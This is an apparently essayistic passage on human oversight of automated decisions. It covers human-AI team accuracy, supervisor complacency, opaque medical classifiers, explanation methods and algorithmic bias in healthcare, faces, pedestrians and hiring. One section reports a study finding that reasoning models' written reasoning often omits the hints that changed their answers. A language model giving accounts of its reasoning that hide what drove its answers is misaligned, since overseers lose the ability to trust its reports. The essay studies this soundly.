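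The result depended heavily on whether the person or the computer was better alone. When people were better, adding the computer's advice gave better results than either achieved alone (g = 0.46). When the computer was better, adding a person made the results worse than the computer's own (g = −0.54). One study used the same design and equally accurate AI for three tasks, and the results for two of them illustrate this pattern.

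| Task | Computer alone | Person alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to reject the computer's answer, while people who are bad at it can't tell which of the computer's answers are wrong. This makes Moor's thought experiment psychologically plausible, because he imagined a computer much better than the people overriding it. It is also a problem for anyone who wants a human override because the computer is so capable, since a person can add the least to the accuracy of a very capable computer.

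The experiments of 2024 mostly involved older kinds of AI, but a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, found the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). The second result uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

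These averages come from very different tasks, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students with less at stake than a pilot or a judge. They also measure performance only on the cases researchers chose, and an override may be most valuable in a case nobody thought to include.

Governments have nevertheless made human oversight a standard safeguard. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". An agency can satisfy the first kind by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. The other two depend on officials being able to tell when the computer is wrong, and Green argues that most of the evidence is against this. London police,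 for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override programs that assess defendants, but typically to detain people the program recommended for release.

Green mentions contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff handling reports of child neglect overrode many of their program's errors. It is also hard to prove that a judge who detained someone was mistaken, because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. But the evidence does at least show that legislators shouldn't assume oversight will work. Green also worries that legislators use oversight to justify programs they would otherwise have rejected, and that vendors and agencies can then blame the official who failed to notice an error.

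He would require a government agency to justify using the program at all, and to show by experiment that its staff can supervise it. The public would review that justification before the agency could start. This seems better than requiring a person to sign off on every decision, although supervisors who know they are being watched during a test may work more carefully than they will a year later.

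### When a better computer gets worse supervision

People tend to stop checking a reliable computer, which some researchers call the control problem. It affects experts as well as novices, and training does not seem to cure it. Adding a second supervisor does not seem to cure it either, because people who share a monitoring task tend to leave some of the effort to each other.

As a result, a more accurate program can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one program makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and its wary supervisor catches 80 of them, leaving 20. An improved version makes 40 mistakes, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches 10, leaving 30. A third version makes 5 mistakes, so its results are the best of the three even if the supervisor catches none. The danger is greatest when a program is good enough that people stop checking it but still makes mistakes that matter.

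Some of these researchers conclude that people should generally not use a tool for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions if it is likely to make its supervisors complacent, unless it is significantly better than a human expert. Inattention hardly matters when a tool is that reliable, but otherwise a complacent supervisor provides false reassurance. They make a cautious exception for obviously unreliable tools, because people stay alert when using them and may still learn something useful from them.

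The rule seems too strict in one respect. Suppose a physician alone misses 100 tumours, a program alone misses 120, and a physician supervising the program catches 40 of the ones it misses. Leaving false alarms aside, together they miss 80, so a hospital that rejected the program because it wasn't better than a physician would miss 20 more tumours. A defender of the rule could reply that supervision gets worse with time. If the physician eventually catches only ten of the program's misses, together they miss 110, which is worse than the physician alone. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring how many mistakes its physicians catch, perhaps by occasionally inserting known errors, which may also help keep them alert.

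Another solution is to divide the task so that nobody spends the day watching for rare mistakes. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which insures everyone in the country against injury, designed software that can accept simple claims but can't decline any. Staff decide all the claims it doesn't accept, so the software's mistakes cost the corporation money but never deny an injured person compensation. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and computers did better when they divided the work, although they warn that this might reflect other differences between the experiments.

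The airliner that landed safely on the Hudson River in 2009 is another example. The University at Buffalo's reading list for Moor's article includes it and mentions William Langewiesche's argument that its computerised flight controls were the real hero. The captain chose the river, and the computer helped keep the aircraft within safe limits as he flew it there. If we ask only whether one should have been able to override the other, we miss how well the work was divided between them.

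### Withdrawing the computer later

Moor's third rule concerns the power to override a particular decision, but people can give that up and still be able to stop using the computer. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't take over when a child runs into the road. Waymo can still suspend its service, as it did during the San Francisco power cut, and regulators can revoke a company's permission to operate, as California did with Cruise.

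Withdrawal avoids many of the weaknesses of overriding in the moment. People have weeks rather than seconds to decide, and they can look for a pattern across thousands of trips instead of guessing from one. Moor's view seems to require the power to withdraw a computer, since the continuing responsibility to question its competence would be pointless if people could not act on the answer.

But withdrawal comes too late for the people whose accidents provide the evidence. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, more than four months after the first. If the second crew had been able to override MCAS effectively, the 157 people on board might have lived. Being able to override a system in the moment is therefore most valuable while the system is new and its faults are unknown, provided the people operating it can use the override well.

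Withdrawal also becomes harder as people depend more on the computer. If a city closes its bus routes because robotaxis are cheaper, or a generation grows up without learning to drive, the government may keep the legal power to take the cars off the road but find it almost impossible to use. Keeping that power usable means paying for alternatives that look unnecessary as long as the computer works. Withdrawing the computer after a decision like launching a nuclear missile would achieve nothing, so any human check has to come before the launch.

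## Can we rely on a classifier when nobody can say why it decides as it does?

Someone deciding whether to override a computer usually wants to know why it gave its answer. For many learned classifiers, not even the people who built them can explain this. Moor thought this need not prevent us from relying on a computer, because he considered analysing its program useful but not essential in principle.

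Moor's claim is harder to defend for modern classifiers than for the programs he knew, because MYCIN's builders could at least read its rules. It holds up well where researchers have tested a classifier in the work it will do. It holds up much less well where they have tested it only on old data, because a classifier can score well on that data for reasons that no longer apply once people rely on it.

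### Why a deep network is opaque

Samuel could read his checkers program's scoring formula because each weight belonged to a feature he had named, such as freedom to move. In a deep network (a neural network with many layers), hardly any weights belong to features a person has named. A network that reads scans starts from the brightness of every pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Each later layer does the same with the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra gives a simplified picture in which the early layers deal with pixels, the middle ones with edges and contrasts, and the last ones with the whole image.

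Developers can print out every weight, but the list does little to explain a diagnosis, which depends on how all the weights combine. If 100 units each take input from every pixel of an image 1,000 pixels square, that layer alone has 100 million weights. One of them might only make a certain pixel count slightly against unit 17. Networks for images usually share weights between pixels, which reduces the number, but they still tend to have millions, more than anyone can hold in mind. Training the same network again from different starting weights can also produce quite different final weights that work about equally well.

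Secrecy and lack of expertise can also make a system opaque. Jenna Burrell distinguished these from the opacity of scale in 2016, according to Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Some systems are black boxes only because their developers claim them as trade secrets, and a court order could force disclosure. In other cases the user may not know enough to read the code, and a hired expert could explain it. Neither remedy would help much with a network too large for anyone to follow, so a hospital that can't get an explanation from a vendor should find out which problem it has.

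### The case for relying on the record

Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it's still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that tested accuracy should matter most in medical classifiers. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients get some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

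Good explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the plausible theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Those patients would have been better off if their surgeons had relied less on the theory and checked sooner whether removing more tissue led to better results.

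The comparison with drugs has limits, though. Regulators now normally require a new drug to be tested on patients before doctors can prescribe it, while developers have tested many classifiers only on stored data. A lithium tablet also contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a classifier's inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner. The comparison therefore supports relying on an opaque classifier only if it has been through something like a drug trial, and many have not.

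In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) compares opaque AI with human experts. A patient can't fully follow a specialist's reasoning without similar training, yet it's reasonable to defer to the specialist, even when the stakes are high. But other specialists can follow that reasoning and object to it. There may be no one who can do this for a deep network, in which case the patient loses the protection of expert review as well as an explanation.

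Durán and Jongsma give the most developed argument for relying on a program's track record. They think doctors can be justified in believing an opaque program's results if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four ways to judge reliability from earlier work on computer simulations, none of which requires tracing the calculation. Developers can compare the program's output with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts to assess the results.

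Justified belief in a program's result still doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors would have to deliberate about how to act on a reliable result even if they understood the program perfectly.

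The phrase "most of the time" leaves a gap in the argument, because a program can be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about most patients of some uncommon kind. Testers can check each kind of patient separately, but only if they think to group patients in the right way, and they have little to guide them when the program is opaque.

### Justification without explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people often ask for an explanation when they need a justification. They draw on the philosophy of action, which distinguishes a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which is a consideration that makes the act a good one. An appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't usually try to find out what the judge was really thinking. In the same way, a patient whom a model places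 low in the queue for a kidney is owed a morally acceptable justification, which might refer to medical need and the chance of a successful transplant. Learning how the model's weights produced that placing wouldn't help the patient much. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

They add that understanding a program isn't enough to make us trust it either. They imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less.

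The example works, but it also counts against them. People can object to the rule about sports cars because they can read it. If the same rule were hidden in a deep network, the few patients it affected would be placed a little lower in the queue, and anyone reviewing the results would probably miss it. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that understanding a process can be enough to make someone distrust it. That seems a strong reason to want understanding, since people who use a computer's decisions need to know when to stop relying on them.

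Justifying a decision after the fact also requires some other way to tell whether it was a good one. A hospital can check a kidney queue against its own criteria. If only the classifier can see a tumour in a scan, the hospital has no such check and must rely on how often the classifier has been right.

### Putting an opaque classifier on trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is about the best record anyone has collected for a classifier of this kind. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. In the other group, deep-learning software first assessed each mammogram, sorted it for reading by one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

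The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. This is a better measure than agreement with radiologists, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologists miss will often show up later. The table gives the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of cancers found come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

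| Result | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. They were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target, fairly narrowly, but it didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

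The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates in the table imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the other cancers, but some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity and exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. None of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes.

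Even so, this is good evidence for relying on the software in that role, and nobody had to explain any of the software's scores to get it. The evidence is about the software working with Swedish radiologists, who still read every examination. In November 2026, England's health service began a larger trial, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The service invites women from age 50 to 71 every three years, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* reports. Sweden invites women at least every two years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow in England before the next screening. This is one reason not to assume that the Swedish result will carry over.

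Some classifiers work with less supervision. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its output. Among 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. It met the targets set in advance with the US drug regulator, although it missed about one case in eight.

Opacity matters less when a person can check the answer directly. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors using such software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The doctor doesn't need to know why the software marked a spot, because she can look at it herself, but this check doesn't cover growths the software fails to mark.

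### The pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They hoped doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model, made of readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

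The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved so many that they died less often than other patients. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, described the case with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers decided that the network was too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about.

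An example with invented numbers shows why testing wouldn't have caught the mistake. Suppose 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die, and that asthma patients die at a rate of 20% with ordinary care but only 5% with intensive care. Nearly all the asthma patients in the records had intensive care, so the model learns to predict 5% for them. When developers test it on records they had set aside, its predictions look accurate, because those asthma patients also had intensive care and 5% of them died. If a hospital then uses the model to send low-risk patients home, asthma patients will lose the care that made them low-risk, and their death rate will rise to 20% or more.

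A defender of relying on a classifier's track record can answer that the model correctly predicted what it had learned to predict, the risk of death under normal hospital practice, and that it would be a mistake to use it for a different decision. On this view, people should use a classifier only for the exact purpose it was tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

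That is correct but incomplete, and it would have protected the asthma patients. But nobody noticed that there were two different decisions until somebody read the rule about asthma. A trial in which the model chose whom to send home would also have revealed the problem, but only after some patients had died. So Moor is right that a record could have shown the model to be incompetent without any analysis of the program, but reading the rule was quicker and harmed no patients.

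### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A classifier learns whatever helps it match the labels. If an irrelevant feature accompanies a disease in the training data, the classifier may use that feature instead of signs of the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a Stanford system for diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays that used the type of scanner. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). In the training data, X-rays of infected patients came largely from different sources than X-rays of uninfected patients. The networks relied partly on details such as text markers on the images, and did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals.

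Suppose a tuberculosis clinic and a general hospital supply equal numbers of X-rays to train a classifier. At the clinic 90% of patients have the disease, and at the hospital 10% do. The two sites use different types of scanner. A classifier that uses only the scanner type to label every clinic patient as infected and every hospital patient as healthy will be right 90% of the time. Its accuracy will be about the same on X-rays that the developers kept out of training, because these come from the same two sites. At a third site with a single scanner, it will give every patient the same answer.

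The Prindle Institute's essay objects that the scanner type is the wrong sort of reason for a diagnosis, however strong the correlation. It compares this with a riot in which 99 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard. Many philosophers would refuse to convict any one prisoner on that figure alone. The comparison doesn't fit medicine very well, since doctors routinely use such statistics. If 99% of the people scanned on one machine had tuberculosis, a sensible doctor would want to test the next person immediately. Relying on the scanner type is a problem because the correlation breaks down when the patients or the machines change.

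Such a change is called distribution shift, meaning that the cases a classifier is used on differ from the cases it learned from. It can make even a classifier that uses no shortcuts less reliable, for example if a disease starts to affect younger people. MYCIN had a similar problem when new antibiotics appeared. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, wasn't equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

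Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. Its area under the curve was 0.63. If you picked one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model would score the first higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The hospitals hadn't noticed how poorly the model performed in routine use.

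Developers can guard against much of this without understanding their models. They can test on data from hospitals not used in training, keep measuring performance after release, and check whether the classifier still works when they crop out the markers on an X-ray. But someone has to suspect the markers before trying that last test, and that usually takes some idea of what the classifier is using.

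### Should people use simpler models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An interpretable model might be a short list of rules, or a points system in which a doctor adds two points for one symptom and three for another. Hatherley and colleagues report her view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She thinks this is especially true when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure. Developers who can see what a model is doing may also notice errors in their data and end up with a more accurate model. She would allow a black box for high-stakes decisions only if nobody could show that an interpretable model was as good.

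The pneumonia data support her. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of model that adds up separate contributions from each factor and from some pairs of factors. Doctors can inspect each contribution as a graph. They reported that the model was as accurate as the best methods available. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see this and remove it.

Mishra doubts that readable models can perform as well as deep networks on every task, especially with images. Deep networks do well because they track so many variables at once, which is also why people can't follow them. As computers become more powerful and data sets grow, models that people must be able to understand may fall further behind. This isn't settled, since Hatherley and colleagues mention image networks that developers restricted to make them more readable without losing much accuracy.

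At the rates found in the Swedish trial, about 800 of every 100,000 women screened had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. A readable model that lowered sensitivity by one percentage point would miss about eight more of these cancers. Some hospitals might accept that to guard against a hidden fault that could cause hundreds to be missed. They can't choose sensibly unless developers build and test both models, so Rudin's demand that developers at least try to build a readable one seems reasonable, even if she's too optimistic about the results.

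A readable model also protects people only if someone with the right knowledge reads it. A programmer who knew nothing about lungs could have read the asthma rule and seen nothing odd.

Hatherley and colleagues give a different argument against putting accuracy first. Patients benefit from what doctors do with a classifier's output, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, especially after seeing it make a mistake. A slightly less accurate system that doctors use well could therefore help more patients. A randomised trial that Sánchez reviews does show that doctors don't automatically become as accurate as the computer they use. The language model GPT-4 scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it 74%. But GPT-4 gives reasons in fluent English when asked, so the trial is hardly evidence that more explanation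 would have closed the gap.

### Do explanations added afterwards help?

Many developers keep the black box and add a second program to explain it. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the black box and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. If a bank's classifier refused Steve a loan, LIME might show that his low income counted most. Babic and colleagues point out that this explanation holds only for applicants similar to Steve. The weighted sum is like a straight line, which can follow a curve near one point but not along its whole length, so a different applicant would need a different sum. Even Steve might find that the sum no longer fits him once he has raised his income by the amount it implied he needed.

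Another method, SHAP, uses a technique from game theory for sharing costs. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi ride. Alice would pay $10 alone, Bob would pay $15 alone, and together they pay $20. If Alice books first, she accounts for $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, he accounts for $15 and Alice adds $5. Averaging the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50. SHAP treats a classifier's inputs as the passengers and its score as the fare, so it can be used to show how much a patient's age or blood pressure contributed to the score.

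Durán and Jongsma object that the explaining program may itself be opaque, in which case people have replaced one black box with another. The warning is fair, but even an approximate explanation can expose a bad mistake. If SHAP had shown that asthma was lowering pneumonia patients' risk scores, a doctor would have known something was wrong without needing the exact figure.

Explanations of how images are classified tend to be less useful. A saliency map colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the result, but a bright patch over the lung doesn't show what the network found there. Some maps don't even show which parts influenced the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Several methods still produced maps that looked much the same,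 so those maps couldn't have revealed much about what the networks had learned.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such maps protect doctors from bad advice. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added maps that could have revealed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice, and the difference between the two drops could easily have been chance. Training may not solve the problem either, since Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had been taught about AI.

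These results are about busy clinicians looking at one patient at a time. Explanations seem more useful to investigators, who can compare thousands of them and follow up anything strange. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to help search for shortcuts, then tested the possible shortcuts they found. When explanations are used this way, to decide what to test, some can be wrong without doing much harm.

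### When a language model explains itself

When MYCIN's builders changed a rule, its advice and explanation changed together. A language model can write a much more convincing explanation of its answer, but that explanation may leave out the factors that determined the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Much newer models have replaced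 both, so the percentages may be out of date. The test is still good because it compares what a model writes with what demonstrably changed its answer.

Human decision makers are also often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards, according to research quoted by Hatherley and colleagues. That's a good reply to anyone who demands perfectly accurate explanations from machines alone. Written reasons can still be useful, whether they come from a person or a machine, and the distinction drawn by Babic and colleagues helps show why. A physician can check whether the test results that a language model cites are real and whether they support the diagnosis. If they are and do, she has a good reason to accept the diagnosis, however the model produced it. But she can't assume that the same reason will determine the model's answer for her next patient.

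### When is a record enough?

Moor's claim is true in principle and sometimes in practice. The Swedish trial tested an opaque classifier on the decision it was going to help make, with ordinary patients and an outcome that didn't depend on the classifier's output. A Swedish clinic that uses the same software in the same way has good reason to rely on it. Understanding the classifier's weights would give the clinic some further reason, but probably less than continuing to count interval cancers would.

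A classifier's record is a much weaker reason to rely on it if using it will change the outcome it predicts, as with the asthma patients. The same is true if a hospital with different patients or equipment starts using it before anyone has tested it there. Testing it on more old cases from the original hospitals won't fix either problem. The developers have to run a new trial or find out what information the classifier is using. If a trial could kill people, they should find out as much as they can before running one.

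People can inspect a classifier without reading its millions of weights. Someone who knew how pneumonia patients were treated could have spotted the danger from the training records alone, by asking why so few people with asthma had died. A hospital buying an opaque classifier can ask where its training data came from, how doctors had treated those patients, and how the sick and the healthy differed apart from the disease. If the vendor won't answer, a contract requiring disclosure can fix that kind of opacity.

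## What if the computer's decisions are biased?

A classifier with an excellent overall record can still serve one group of people much worse than another. People call this bias, but the word has two meanings. In statistics, a bias is a systematic error, which tends in one direction instead of cancelling out. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight is biased in this sense, but it isn't unfair to anyone. In ethics and law, bias usually means an unfair difference between groups.

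A program that consistently underestimates how well women repay loans is biased in both senses. But a program can be unfair without making systematic errors in its predictions, as was a widely used health program in the United States.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one commercial program gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

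The developers wanted to predict who would need the most care, but no database records need, so they trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors treating Black patients differently. By predicting costs accurately, the program therefore underestimated Black patients' need. The pneumonia model made a similar mistake about asthma, because the records it learned from also reflected the care patients had received.

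This happened even though the program never used patients' race. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, a commentary on the case, Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn that removing a sensitive fact often fails to prevent bias because the remaining data carry traces of the same discrimination.

Changing the prediction target helped much more. The researchers trained three new programs on the hospital's data, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each rated highest risk.

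| What the program predicted | Share of all costs these patients generated | Share of these patients who were Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Any of these targets would have been defensible, yet the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The paper's best-known figure is higher, an estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health to replace healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. A program has to predict health in advance, so the table is probably a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by choosing a different target.

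Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile of scores for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

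### Faces missing from the data

Bias can also enter through the examples. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program was wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. This difference was hard to see from the programs' overall accuracy, which was between about 88% and 94%.

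The companies hadn't published their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't prove the cause. But they found that about 80% of the people in one standard collection of faces, and 86% in another, had lighter skin.

Training works by reducing the total number of mistakes, so it tends to neglect small groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training photographs show darker-skinned women. An adjustment that corrects ten mistakes about everyone else and adds eight about these women lowers the total, so training will favour it. The error rate for the women rises by 16 percentage points, while the rate for everyone else falls by about one.

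The companies improved their programs quickly after the audit. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the three programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. But Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. Publicity seems to have influenced mainly the companies it named. A company can also respond to bias by dropping the task, as Microsoft did in 2022 when it announced that it would stop offering software that guesses gender from faces.

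### Do vehicles see some pedestrians less well?

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight programs that locate pedestrians in street photographs. On average, the programs missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did worse on children. More training photographs of children might not close this gap, because a child takes up less of the picture and small objects are harder to detect.

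The average results for skin tone were almost equal, although three individual programs missed lighter-skinned pedestrians significantly more often. The results for gender depended on the time of day. The programs missed about 17% of both men and women in daylight, but 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women at night. A developer who tested them only in daylight would have released them without finding the gender gap at night. Bias can enter this way whenever people use a program in conditions in which they haven't tested it.

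These were research programs tested on single photographs. A robotaxi takes many successive images of a pedestrian and may also have laser or radar sensors, so the miss rates can't be applied to cars on the road. Even so, the results for children are a good reason for Waymo to publish a separate crash rate for them.

A car could also detect everyone equally well and still treat them differently, as human drivers do. In one American study, drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross than White pedestrians. Some engineers now want to use language models to make driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models have similar biases. The researchers wrote 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian trying to cross, added a personal characteristic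 to each, and asked models whether the car should stop.

Qwen-3, a small model, chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians when their gender was omitted, 61% when they were described as female, and only 10% when they were described as paralysed. The much larger GPT-4o nearly always chose to stop, and its few significant differences were small. None of these models was controlling a car in service, and newer models may behave differently. But the test takes few resources, so a company that plans to put a language model in charge of a car has no good reason to skip it.

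### Learning from past hiring

Sometimes the labels record prejudice. Suppose an employer trains a classifier on old job applications, labelled by whether its recruiters hired the person. If the recruiters turned down good applicants for being over 50, the classifier will learn to do the same. Testing it on more of the recruiters' decisions won't reveal the problem, because the classifier will appear accurate whenever it repeats their prejudice. Deleting applicants' ages may not fix the problem, since a graduation date or a long career history gives much the same information.

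The American lawsuit Mobley v. Workday concerns this kind of indirect discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools repeatedly filtered him out when he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its platform. The court has dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept his claims of disparate impact, that is, that the software disadvantaged certain groups whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

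On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin largely refused to dismiss the amended lawsuit. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that one surviving claim is that the software relies on indicators such as employment gaps, which are more common among people who have been ill. Lin hasn't ruled on whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

Workday calls the claims false. It says that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. Looking only at qualifications doesn't answer the complaint about employment gaps, because an employer might well count continuous employment as a qualification. Whether customers make the decisions depends on how recruiters use the tools. If a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked applications out of 1,000, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 980.

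### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can test a language model for some kinds of bias by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Economists have long tested employers the same way. In a recent field experiment at 108 large American companies, employers called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names.

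In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 such pairs, using real job advertisements. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the human employers did. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results could be chance given the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women. The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to remove prejudice after the initial training caused the reversal, although the experiment couldn't test this.

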